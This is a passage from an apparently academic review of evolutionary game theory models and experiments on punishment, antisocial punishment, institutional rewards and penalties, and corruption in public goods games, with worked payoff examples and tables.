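A tax of 0.2 made this problem worse. A lone specialist in a group of five collects 1, enough to cover a high cost, and specialists dominated most of the combinations of cost and fine that Lee and colleagues tried. They coexisted with cooperators only when the cost was high. At a fine of 0.1 they coexisted with defectors instead, and average income was negative. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tax weakening cooperators more than defectors, but both pay the same tax, so it cannot directly change the difference between them. More likely, specialists can survive on the tax they collect from defectors,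 without anyone contributing.

Small changes could alter which strategies prevailed. With a fine of 0.2, specialists prevailed alongside cooperators at a cost of 0.87 but alongside defectors at 0.88.

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) presented a later model in *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, which divided the tax among all punishers, whether or not they also contributed. Punishers who contributed could take over the lattice, almost regardless of r, when the tax T exceeded the cost of punishing G. In a group of five punishers, each gets back exactly the tax they paid. One who stops punishing saves G but loses a share of the revenue worth T, so punishing is better when T exceeds G. As in Perc's model, this condition does not depend on the lattice.

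Both tax models avoid the second-order problem by assuming that nobody can evade the tax. Lee and colleagues justify this on the grounds that armed specialists can force everyone to pay, but neither model explains how the specialists got that power or what stops them from keeping the money without punishing anyone.

When the tax was too low to cover the cost of punishing, the lattice again affected the outcome. With a cost of 1, a tax of 0.2 and a fine of 0.9, cooperators coexisted with defectors at high values of r and died out as r fell. At still lower values, such as 3.2, cooperation returned through a cycle of defectors, cooperators and punishers who contributed. Lowering r helps defectors displace cooperators, which benefits the punishers, who displace defectors.

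## Punishment aimed at cooperators

In nearly all the models described so far, nobody can fine a player for contributing. Participants in experiments can, and this behavior, called antisocial punishment, is common in some places.

### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran one experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. As in Zurich, players in groups of four chose how many of their 20 tokens to contribute, and contributions earned the same returns. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, either with or without punishment. When punishment was allowed, a player could spend up to ten tokens to fine each of the others, and each token spent took three from the target. Players did not learn who had fined them.

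Herrmann and colleagues counted a fine as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The definition covers cases where someone who gave 2 tokens fined someone who gave 4, so the targets had not always given much compared with the rest of their group.

Students in different cities punished free-riders to a similar extent but differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who gave at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, but students in some other cities fined these people as harshly as they fined free-riders.

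| City, from least to most antisocial punishment | Mean contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions. The rank correlation between a city's antisocial punishment and its contributions was −0.90. The pattern also held among groups in the same city, where one more point of antisocial punishment on average went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed. However, part of the correlation between cities may arise because low contributions lead to antisocial punishment, since students in cities with a lot of it already contributed less in the first round with punishment,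 before anyone had imposed a fine.

One explanation is revenge, since someone fined for giving too little may retaliate against the generous members, who are the most likely to have imposed the fine. In seven cities, players who had received more fines in one round clearly imposed more antisocial fines in the next. But when Rand and Nowak (2011) reanalysed the data in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, they found antisocial fines in the first round, which revenge cannot explain. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players may also want to do better than the rest, resent people whose generosity makes them look bad, or want everybody to behave alike. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* points out that, whatever their motive, these punishers pay to harm people whose generosity benefits them.

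Herrmann and colleagues compared the results with each country's survey answers on whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified, and with an index of its rule of law, which covers the courts, the police and crime. Students from countries with stricter views on cheating punished free-riders more and cooperators less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished cooperators less, but did not punish free-riders significantly more. The study had one group of students from each of 16 cities, so these correlations cannot show whether good courts discourage revenge or whether people who dislike revenge find it easier to maintain good courts.

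The harm also depends on the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the ordinary public goods game, antisocial punishment again reduced cooperation. When the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received, players punished less, and the option to punish raised contributions substantially. However, *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that fines on cooperators can help to sustain cooperation if they come from people who cooperate only when others do and fall on people who cooperate regardless. The likely reason is that unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit.

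### When every type can punish every other

Rand and Nowak added antisocial punishment to the voluntary game, in which punishers of defectors had kept cooperation going most of the time. Players contribute, defect or stay out, and decide separately whether to fine contributors, defectors and non-participants, which gives 24 strategies.

They calculated the long-run shares for 100,000 random combinations of r, σ, γ and β, assuming exploration was very rare. On average, contributors made up 34% of the population without punishment and 87% when the only punishment allowed was contributors fining defectors. With all 24 strategies, the figure fell back to 34%, and contributors rarely held a majority.

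The reason is that each type in the voluntary game is vulnerable to one other type and can protect itself with fines.

- Defectors replace contributors, unless the contributors fine defectors.
- Non-participants replace defectors, unless the defectors fine non-participants.
- Contributors replace non-participants, unless the non-participants fine contributors.

In the earlier example of 100 players in groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 1, a lone contributor among non-participants has no partner and earns 1, the same as the non-participants. If the four others in its group each fine it, its payoff falls to −3, while the non-participants lose an average of only 0.012 each. A lone non-participant among defectors who fine people for staying out also gets −3 instead of 1.

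Fining contributors, like fining defectors, does not reduce the punisher's payoff when there is nobody to fine. The habit can therefore spread or disappear among non-participants by drift. When it disappears, contributors take over.

Six of the 24 strategies are enough to show the result. Let C, D and O be the long-run shares of contributors, defectors and non-participants who never punish, and let C\*, D\* and O\* be the shares of those who fine the type that threatens them. As in the calculations for punishment funds, exploration is rare and players always copy a higher earner. The balance equations for the three punishing strategies are

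- contributors who fine defectors: C\*/M = C/M + O/2
- defectors who fine non-participants: D\*/M = D/M + C
- non-participants who fine contributors: O\*/M = O/M + D

The equations for the other three reduce to C = D = O/2. Setting C = D = 1 and O = 2 gives C\* = D\* = M + 1 and O\* = M + 2, so with 100 players each type makes up about a third of the population. The next table compares this result with those under other rules about who may punish. Each row combines punishing and non-punishing players of the same type.

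| Who can punish in the voluntary game | Contributors | Defectors | Non-participants | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Contributors only | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.94 |
| All three types | 33% | 33% | 34% | 1.00 |
| Contributors and defectors, but they cannot fine non-participants | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.94 |

When all three types can punish, average income is the same as when nobody can. Heavier fines don't help, because they protect every type equally well. In Rand and Nowak's randomly chosen settings, contributors made up more than 65% of the population only when cooperation was very productive and fines were tiny, averaging 0.11 compared with 7.45 across all settings.

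In the full model, about four fifths of the players who fined contributors were non-participants, which is a weakness because the 16-city experiment had no non-participants. The model also lets non-participants fine a lone player for being willing to contribute, even though no game takes place without a second participant. When Rand and Nowak removed the option to stay out, defectors who punished contributors became the most common type and cooperation never prevailed. That result does not fit the results from Boston or Copenhagen either.

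They suggest that many people who contribute little in a compulsory game would prefer not to play, and that these people bring the habits of non-participants into the laboratory. They tested this in two online experiments. Four players with 40 cents each could contribute to a pot that doubled, or decline to play and take 50 cents. In the first experiment, 73 people chose whether to play, then played a compulsory game with new partners. Those who had opted out contributed about 20 cents in the compulsory game, and the others about 31.

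The second experiment, with 196 people, added punishment to the compulsory game. On a scale from 0 to 2, people who had opted out chose an average punishment of 0.59 for players who gave at least as much as they did, compared with 0.30 among people who had not opted out. Both results agree with the prediction, but they would also be likely if distrustful or competitive people tend to opt out and to punish generosity, whatever the evolutionary origin of those traits.

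### Frequent exploration

When exploration is common, players keep trying every strategy, including ones that do badly. If only contributors can punish, this exploration helps cooperation even in a compulsory game, because there are always some punishers to make defecting unprofitable. Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that the benefit disappears once players can also punish cooperators.

Suppose defectors, cooperators and punishers are equally common, with r = 3 and groups of five. A defector then loses an average of 1.33 to fines. Contributors lose a net 0.4 by contributing and an average of 0.2 by fining defectors, so they do much better than defectors.

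If contributors and defectors can each fine either type, both or neither, there are eight strategies. Half the population fines contributors and half fines defectors. Contributors and defectors therefore pay two fines each on average, and they lose equal amounts by imposing fines. Contributors again earn 0.4 less than defectors, just as they would without punishment. Hauser and colleagues found much the same in simulations with less extreme exploration rates and with voluntary participation.

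This result depends on the assumption that exploring players take up both kinds of punishment equally often. In the example, contributors do better than defectors if the share of players who fine defectors exceeds the share who fine contributors by more than ten percentage points. The balance between the two kinds of punishment differed across the 16 cities, so there is little reason to expect the two to cancel out everywhere.

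### Sparing the non-participants

In *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), Julián García and Arne Traulsen let contributors and defectors punish each other. According to Hauser and colleagues' description of the model, non-participants could neither punish nor be punished. With this restriction, cooperation recovered when exploration was rare.

The last row of the table above shows why. Defectors may still fine contributors, but this does not help them, because contributors would not replace them anyway. Non-participants always replace defectors who cannot fine them, and punishers can then replace the non-participants. García and Traulsen's later comparison of nine and 24 strategies gave the same contrast.

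Their reply restricts the set of strategies. This is reasonable if people who stay out are beyond reach, like a family that forages alone while others hunt. It is less reasonable for neighbours, who can decline to join an irrigation scheme and still damage its channels. In their 2025 article, García and Traulsen call for an explicit model of the interaction, which would require such a reason for excluding a strategy.

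Hauser and colleagues found that frequent exploration undermined cooperation even with the restriction. Contributors and defectors were then constantly fined and non-participants were not, which made taking part less attractive.

### When others know who punishes

*Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite* (Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen, 2012) kept antisocial punishment as an option but gave players reputations. If others know whom a player punishes, they can adjust their behaviour, which can make punishing defectors profitable.

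Suppose that, in the same game with r = 3 and β = 1, four of the five players contribute only when they expect a fine for withholding. If the fifth is known for fining defectors, each of the four would save 0.4 by withholding but lose 1 to the fine, so they contribute. The punisher also contributes, everyone earns 2, and nobody needs to be fined. If the fifth is instead known for fining contributors, the four keep their money and the antisocial punisher gets nothing from the pot.

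Hilbe and Traulsen argue that antisocial punishment remains possible but loses out when people learn about each other's punishing and respond to it. The 16-city experiment concealed who had imposed each fine, so players could not gain a reputation for how they punished. If Hilbe and Traulsen are right, antisocial punishment should become rarer when players can see who punishes whom.

### Antisocial punishers on a lattice

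In *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (2010), David Rand, Joseph Armao, Mayuko Nakamaru and Hisashi Ohtsuki tested whether population structure would protect cooperators. Players on a lattice played a two-person prisoner's dilemma, and those with low payoffs were more likely to die. The same rule had helped punishers in Nakamaru and Iwasa's models. Hauser and colleagues report that cooperators could no longer invade a population of defectors once antisocial punishment was possible, and they cite similar difficulties in models of populations divided into groups.

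In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion using the public goods game on a square lattice. Their model included cooperators, defectors, punishers who fine all defectors, and antisocial punishers, who defect and fine everyone who contributes. Both kinds of punishment had the same fine and cost.

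Antisocial punishers had little effect at r = 3.8, where cooperators can survive without punishment. With a full cost of 0.4, punishers replaced cooperators at a full fine of 0.229 and eliminated the remaining defectors at 0.361. Antisocial punishers survived only when the cost of punishment was very low and the fine fell within a narrow range.

At r = 3, contributors need punishment to survive. When punishers and antisocial punishers were the only strategies, the punishers died out at every fine and cost. But adding ordinary defectors could let the punishers take over the whole lattice.

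The payoffs at the edge of a cluster help to explain this. In an example with a full fine of 0.8 and a full cost of 0.3, a player on either side of a straight front between punishers and antisocial punishers imposes seven fines and receives seven. Punishment cancels out, so the punisher is 1.6 ahead, as it would be without any fines. At a corner of the cluster, the punisher is outnumbered and falls 2.1 behind the antisocial punisher next to it. Ordinary defectors do not fine punishers, so against them a punisher is only 0.1 behind at a corner and almost 2.5 ahead on a straight front. Punishers can therefore expand against ordinary defectors where antisocial punishers would gradually shrink their cluster.

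Ordinary defectors, in turn, have an advantage over antisocial punishers near a cluster of contributors. On a straight front, an ordinary defector earns 2.80, while an antisocial punisher would earn 2.28 there because it pays for the fines. Ordinary defectors are thus second-order free-riders on antisocial punishment. They form a thin layer around the cluster and spread outwards into the antisocial punishers' territory, while the punishers in the cluster take over the layer from inside.

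Szolnoki and Perc placed two clusters of punishers among antisocial punishers. The smaller cluster was surrounded by a layer of ordinary defectors and grew until punishers filled the lattice. The larger cluster had no such layer and shrank.

This protection works best when the cost of punishing is fairly high, because ordinary defectors then save more by not punishing. With a full fine of 0.52 and a full cost of only 0.065, antisocial punishers displaced punishers, punishers displaced ordinary defectors, and ordinary defectors displaced antisocial punishers, so all three persisted. Antisocial punishers could win if the cost was even lower, and defectors won if it was too high for the fine.

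The mechanism behind Szolnoki and Perc's reply needs a large population. In a run with 640,000 players, starting with equal numbers of each strategy, punishers barely survived the early rounds, and their recovery began from one small cluster. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the less favourable result of 2010 partly to small lattices, where such a cluster may never form. But real communities are small too, which is also a problem for punishment funds, and in a village the punishers would probably die out before one formed. The model also has no non-participants, who did most of the antisocial punishing in Rand and Nowak's model, so the reply doesn't address their result for voluntary games.

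### Can a fund or an authority prevent it?

The standard model of punishment funds excludes antisocial punishment by assumption, because players can pay to fine defectors and people who don't support the fund, but not to fine its supporters for contributing. García and Traulsen removed this restriction in 2019 and found that funds that punish contributors can undermine cooperation when players cannot see which funds exist.

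An advance fee offers some protection against the punishment of contributors. Fining contributors in person costs nothing when everybody defects, so the habit can spread by drift. A fund for fining contributors has trouble getting started, because a defector who pays a fee of 0.7 into it earns −0.7 even when there is nobody to fine, while other defectors earn 0.

But the rule that makes a fund against defectors stable would also stabilise a fund against contributors. Suppose everyone in a group of five defects and pays 0.7 into a fund that fines both contributors and people who do not pay. If each payer again adds 0.7 to the fine, someone who stops paying saves 0.7 but loses 2.8 in fines from the other four. Everyone would be better off without the fund, but nobody could gain by being the only one to stop paying. García and Traulsen did not model funds of this kind.

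A lattice might help contributors when both sides can organise. Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, gave contributors and defectors equally productive funds for rewarding their own type. In a well-mixed population starting with equal numbers of both, defectors won whenever r was below 5. On a lattice with r = 3.5, making both funds more productive could turn a population of defectors into one of contributors, because clusters of contributors benefited from the public good as well as their fund, while clusters of defectors had only their fund. This advantage may not carry over to fines, which harm opponents without raising the income of the cluster that imposes them.

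A central authority can prevent antisocial punishment by taking the power to fine away from individuals. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why modern states discourage revenge and reserve punishment for themselves. Their experiment does not test this idea, because the students had no authority to turn to. If the rule of law reduced antisocial punishment in the experiment, it did so through habits that the students brought with them. A model in which the authority fines only defectors excludes antisocial punishment by assumption, since a corrupt authority can also fine cooperators. Groups can also vote on whom their members may punish, which leaves the choice of targets to the majority.

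## Sanctions from a central institution

A central authority can also prevent second-order free-riding if everyone who takes part must pay for it. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) assumes that such an authority already exists and calculates how large its rewards or penalties must be.

### An entry fee and a budget

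From time to time, N players from a large well-mixed population are invited to a joint venture. Those who decline earn nothing. Those who accept pay an entry fee g, and the game goes ahead if at least two accept. The participants then play the same public goods game as in the punishment-fund models, in which each contribution benefits only the others. Before any sanction, contributors and defectors earn their payoffs from that game without a fund, minus g.

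The authority has a budget of b for each participant, or Sb for a group of S. It either divides this sum among the contributors as a reward or takes it from the defectors in equal fines. The main example has N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and g = 0.5, so players earn 1.5 each if all contribute and −0.5 each if all defect, before any fines.

Suppose first that everyone must play. A lone defector among four contributors saves 1 but bears the whole group's penalty of 5b, so penalties keep defectors out once b exceeds c/N, or 0.2. If all five defect, they share the penalty and lose only b each. A player who switches to contributing then avoids a fine of b and gives up 1, which is worthwhile only if b exceeds c. Between these two values, contributing is the better choice when

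b(1 + x + x² + … + x^(N−1)) > c,

where x is the share of contributors.

For rewards, 1 − x replaces x. A lone contributor among defectors collects the whole 5b, so a budget b just above 0.2 is enough to start contributions. But when everyone contributes, each receives only b, so some players keep defecting unless b exceeds 1.

| Budget per participant (b) | Penalties, compulsory | Penalties, voluntary | Rewards, compulsory | Rewards, voluntary |
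|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | All defect | Nearly all stay out | All defect | Nearly all stay out |
| 0.25 | All contribute if over 89% do at the start; otherwise all defect | All contribute | 11% contribute | Nearly all stay out |
| 0.4 | Same, with a threshold of 64% | All contribute | 36% contribute | 36% contribute |
| 0.7 | Same, with a threshold of 30% | All contribute | 70% contribute | 70% contribute |
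| Above 1 | All contribute | All contribute | All contribute | All contribute |

### Why voluntary entry makes small penalties enough

With a budget of 0.25, the authority can keep defectors from invading a population of contributors but cannot turn a population of defectors into contributors. If people may stay out, it doesn't need to, because non-participants replace the defectors and contributors then replace the non-participants, as in the voluntary games without an authority. Once contributors are common, a fine of 1.25 on any lone defector keeps defection from returning.

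The last step may take several attempts. While most people stay out, many groups have only two members, and the penalty for a lone defector in a pair is just 2b, or 0.5. Defecting is still profitable at that level, so defectors can come back and restart the cycle. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, classified the model's possible outcomes and showed that penalties deter a lone defector even in pairs when b exceeds c/2. When b is between c/N and c/2, the population needs small random changes to bring it close enough to full cooperation, but it eventually gets there and stays.

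The budget needed to establish cooperation thus falls from c to c/N, or one fifth of c in groups of five. This reduction requires an authority that can direct the whole group's budget at one offender. Sasaki and colleagues got the same result when the authority punished a single defector as an example, and when they capped individual fines, provided that a lone defector still lost more than it saved by defecting. Their model leaves out what the authority would spend to find out who had defected.

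Making participation voluntary does little to help rewards promote cooperation. At a budget of 0.25, rewards in the compulsory game would leave 11% of players contributing and an average income of about −0.16. When players can avoid this loss by opting out, they do, and cooperation disappears. With larger budgets, rewards produce the same mixture of contributors and defectors whether participation is voluntary or compulsory.

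Sasaki and colleagues also made participants pay for the incentives by adding b to the entry fee. With penalties just above the minimum, everyone contributes and nobody is fined, but participants still pay the extra fee and earn almost 1.3. In a compulsory game, penalties large enough to convert defectors would leave participants with less than 0.5. Rewards above 1 would bring everyone's income to 1.5, because contributors get the extra fee back, but each participant would first have to pay more than 1.5. Penalties therefore require a smaller fee, but rewards leave participants with more if the authority can collect and return the larger sums without loss.

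Penalties also lose their advantage when people who refuse to join an agreement still play the game. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, modelled two firms that usually gain by adopting different technologies and can commit to doing so beforehand. At every budget they tried, rewards for keeping the commitment produced more coordination than penalties for breaking it, probably because rewards give firms a reason to commit, whereas firms can avoid penalties by refusing to commit.

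### Rewarding first and punishing later

Rewards are good at starting cooperation and penalties at protecting it, so an authority might use rewards first and then penalties. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) worked out when to switch in a compulsory game. Contributors in their model get back a share of their own contribution, so with r = 2, c = 1 and groups of five, defecting saves 0.6 rather than 1. The next table gives the budget per participant at which contributing becomes the better choice.

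| Share of contributors | With rewards | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Close to 100% | 0.60 | 0.12 |

A central institution with a fixed budget has the most effect when it spends the budget on few people. It should therefore reward contributors while they are the minority and fine defectors once defectors are the minority. If it switches when half the population contributes, a budget of 0.31 leads to full cooperation from any starting point. Rewards alone or fines alone need about twice that budget.

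The switching point depends on how much harm or benefit each unit of spending produces, but not on the budget or on r. If a unit spent on fines takes 1.5 from defectors and a unit spent on rewards gives contributors 1, the authority should switch at about 38%, and a budget of 0.25 is enough.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a square lattice of 10,000 players, starting with one cooperator. The authority applied its rule separately in each group of five, so it could reward in one place and punish in another. With a budget of 0.22, rewards alone produced scattered patches of cooperators with defectors among them, while the combined policy led to full cooperation. Rewards first created patches where cooperators were in the majority, and local fines then eliminated the remaining defectors and let the patches grow. In a well-mixed population, the same budget would leave the share of cooperators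 at about 31%, because they would never reach the majority at which the authority switches to fines.

Information about each neighbourhood worked better than information about the whole population. An authority that knows only that 31% of the whole population cooperates keeps giving rewards everywhere, even in neighbourhoods where a few fines would be enough to complete the shift to cooperation.

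The combined policy was also the cheapest of the three that Chen and colleagues compared. Removing a single defector from a population of cooperators cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more with rewards, because the authority had to keep paying nearly everyone until the defector was gone. Their proof of optimality shows only that the policy gives contributors the greatest possible advantage for a fixed budget at each moment. The policy does not necessarily minimise the total cost when the authority can vary its spending.

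### Minimising the expected cost

The Anh Han, Manh Hong Duong and their co-authors treat the total bill as the quantity to minimise. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, derived the expected cost for a well-mixed population of M players. The calculation begins when one player adopts the opposite strategy from everyone else and ends when one of the two strategies has taken over. If n_j is the expected number of time steps with j cooperators and C_j is what the authority spends in each of them, the expected cost is

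E = n₁C₁ + n₂C₂ + … + n_(M−1)C_(M−1).

If one unit of spending changes a payoff by one unit, and j of M players cooperate, the authority spends jθ to reward every cooperator by θ or (M − j)θ to fine every defector by θ.

The authority also wants cooperation to prevail for at least a share ω of the time. In a game where defectors have the same payoff lead D however many cooperators there are, this requires

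θ ≥ D + ln[ω/(1 − ω)] / [(M − 1)s],

where s is the strength of selection. For the public goods game with groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and 100 players, D is about 0.42. A target of 90% cooperation then requires an incentive of 0.65 when s = 0.1 and 0.45 when s = 1. When players respond more strongly to payoffs, the authority needs to do little more than cancel the defectors' lead.

An incentive slightly larger than the minimum needed to offset the defectors' payoff advantage can cost the institution less in total. At the minimum, the numbers of cooperators and defectors drift up and down for a long time while the institution keeps paying. A slightly larger incentive lets one strategy take over sooner. With 100 players and very strong selection, raising the reward just above the point where both strategies earn the same cuts the expected total cost by about 40%. Raising it much further increases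 the cost again, because each payment is larger and the takeover can hardly get any faster.

Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, found this rise, fall and renewed rise in cost in the prisoner's dilemma when selection was strong. The pattern depends on the game. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, the cost rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, because cooperation needs little support once most people cooperate. In a model of climate risk, where a group may lose everything if too few members contribute, the pattern was more pronounced when the risk was high.

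*Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022) considers an authority that either rewards all cooperators or fines all defectors, whichever is cheaper at each point. If both are equally efficient, it switches from rewards to fines once half the players cooperate, as in Chen and colleagues' policy. When 100 players respond very strongly to payoffs and the incentive exceeds the defectors' payoff advantage, converting a population of defectors costs about 27% of what either method would cost alone.

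An authority can also stop paying rewards once the number of cooperators passes a set limit, a scheme that Duong, Durbac and Han (2024) studied in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*. If the authority supports only a single remaining cooperator, the expected cost never falls as the reward rises, so offering more than the minimum saves nothing.

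### The cheapest policy and total welfare

A policy that requires little spending by the authority may still be bad for the population. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) defined welfare as the players' total payoff minus the authority's spending. Equally efficient rewards and penalties led to the same level of cooperation, but welfare was positive over a much wider range of settings with rewards. A fine reduces a player's payoff and the authority must also spend money to impose it, whereas a reward returns at least part of the spending to a player.

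Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) quantified this comparison in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. They found that the incentive that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the level that cancels the defectors' payoff advantage, and that it often differs from the incentive that meets a cooperation target with the least spending. For penalties, the welfare-maximising level was usually zero, but it was positive in a game where helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.2 and raised the recipient's by 5. With 100 players, rewards produced higher welfare than penalties of equal efficiency and equal effect on payoffs, as long as each unit of spending changed a payoff by at least 0.09.

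These results depend on an odd measure of welfare which, like the cost calculation, covers only the periods when both cooperators and defectors are present. If a reward passes on every unit the authority spends, it is a pure transfer, so total income depends only on how many people cooperate and should rise with the reward. In Nguyen and colleagues' measure, however, welfare peaks and then falls as the reward grows. With 100 players and very strong selection, it is about 40% lower when the reward makes cooperation almost permanent than when the reward exactly cancels the defectors' lead and cooperation prevails only half the time. This happens because slower contests last for more periods, so the measure counts more income.

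The measure also leaves out the main advantage of penalties. When everyone cooperates, an authority has nobody to fine, while a reward scheme must keep paying everyone and cover any losses in delivery. Sasaki and colleagues do count these periods of full cooperation, and they include the cost of keeping penalties ready. Much of the disagreement about whether rewards or penalties are better comes from this difference in accounting.

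In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and then copied the best-scoring neighbour. Two cooperators earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 1.8 and the cooperator earned nothing. A global authority paid every cooperator whenever the number of cooperators in the population was below a limit. A local authority paid only cooperators who had too few cooperating neighbours.

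The global policy worked only if payments continued until almost everyone cooperated. The local policy could establish cooperation without paying cooperators who already had enough support. With a limit of three cooperating neighbours, the cheapest reward that kept at least 90% of players cooperating was about 2.6 per cooperator. Welfare was highest at about 3.0, which cost the authority more.

This gap is better evidence that the two aims can differ, but it doesn't show that a community should pay the higher reward. The money comes from outside the population and, unless Nguyen and colleagues specified otherwise, all of it reaches the players. Spending and rewards then cancel out in the welfare total, so a larger reward adds no net cost, even if it makes cooperation spread only a little faster or further. A community that had to raise the money through taxes, and lost some of it in the process,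 might prefer the lower reward of 2.6.

An authority can also support people who already reward or punish each other. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) added an authority to a prisoner's dilemma in which some cooperators fine defectors and others reward cooperators. Subsidizing these two types raised cooperation and welfare considerably, whereas subsidizing ordinary cooperators had little effect. Fining the peer punishers and rewarders, as a state might do to stop vigilantes or bribery, reduced cooperation and welfare. Among the penalties, only fines on defectors worked consistently.

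### Authorities that take bribes

These models assume that the authority, like the punishment funds, takes no bribes. In the game with an entry fee, a lone defector saves 1 by defecting and faces a fine of 1.25, so the defector would gain by paying an official any bribe below 1 to avoid the fine. Raising the fine helps deter defection only if it lets the official demand more than 1. If officials compete for bribes or accept small ones, even a very large fine may deter nobody.

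In *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, Sherief Abdallah and colleagues (2014) modelled players who could bribe a central authority. With bribery possible, central punishment no longer sustained cooperation. A weaker authority did better than a strong one because it left room for peer punishers, who could restore cooperation when the authority was corrupt. This reverses the lesson of the model in which a punishment fund drove out peer punishers, because a community that forbids peer punishment loses its protection if the authority can be bribed.

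People could instead monitor the authority, but monitoring is itself a public good. In *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (2019), Joung-Hun Lee, Yoh Iwasa, Ulf Dieckmann and Karl Sigmund let players pay to monitor the institution that punishes free-riders. While many players monitor it, the institution stays honest, and monitoring seems a waste of money. Players then stop paying for it, corruption breaks out and cooperation collapses, which makes monitoring worthwhile again. These swings either continue indefinitely or gradually die down, but corruption persists in both cases. Lowering the cost of monitoring, for example through greater transparency, reduces corruption.

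In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of bribery in an experiment with human participants. One member of each group was the leader and could punish the others based on how much they contributed to a public good. In some treatments, the others could also offer the leader money. The researchers varied the leader's power to punish and the return on contributions. In further treatments, they made the leader's behaviour visible or required the leader to have a stake in the public good.

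The possibility of bribery reduced contributions by 25%. Stronger leaders normally raise contributions in such games, but they had the opposite effect when bribery was possible, presumably because a leader who can do more harm can also extract more. Transparency and giving the leader a stake helped under some conditions. But when the leader was weak and the return on contributions was low, these measures reduced contributions further, possibly because people who see a leader taking bribes learn that bribery is normal.

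Participants who had grown up in more corrupt societies accepted more bribes. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the same rules may work differently depending on what people expect from officials. The models leave out these expectations because their players only compare payoffs.

### Who founds the authority and pays for it

An entry fee solves the second-order problem only if someone can exclude people who refuse to pay. Such exclusion is easy to imagine at a private club or fenced pasture, but much harder at a coastal fishery. A tax on everyone, as in the lattice models with paid specialists, has a similar requirement. Chen and colleagues found that sharing the cost equally leaves their results unchanged. But in a population of defectors who earn nothing from the game, an authority with a budget of 0.31 would have to collect that amount from each defector before producing any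 benefit.

Work on cost and welfare usually assumes instead that an outside donor pays for enforcement. This may fit a government that supports a village scheme or an international body that funds conservation, but it replaces the question of how people came to pay for enforcement with the question of why the donor does. Models in which players set up their own fund come closer to explaining the origin of an institution, but they bring back the problem of players who don't pay.

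The founders would also need to know who contributed, agree on a budget and find officials willing to enforce the rules for the pay on offer. None of the incentive models gives officials a payoff, so an official cannot gain by neglecting the job. Sasaki acknowledges that how such an order could arise is "left entirely open".

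## Experiments in which people choose the institution

A community can acquire sanctions without anyone planning them if people move to places that punish free-riders and leave places that don't. In several experiments, participants have chosen the rules they play under by moving between communities or by voting. The experimenters supplied the rules, so the results show which institutions people adopt when they are available, not how people invent them.

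### Moving to a community with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach began this line of work in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes their experiment in detail. Seven groups of 12 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Each player could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot that grew by a factor of 1.6.

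Members of the sanctioning community then saw what each of the others had contributed and could spend up to 20 further tokens to fine or reward them. Each token spent on a fine took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. Players in the other community kept these 20 tokens. A player therefore earned 40 tokens if nobody contributed, and 52 if everyone contributed fully and nobody paid for sanctions.

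| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing it, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share choosing it, final round | 93% | 7% |
| Mean contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Mean contribution, final round | 19.4 | 0 |
| Mean earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Mean earnings, final round | 51.5 | 40 |

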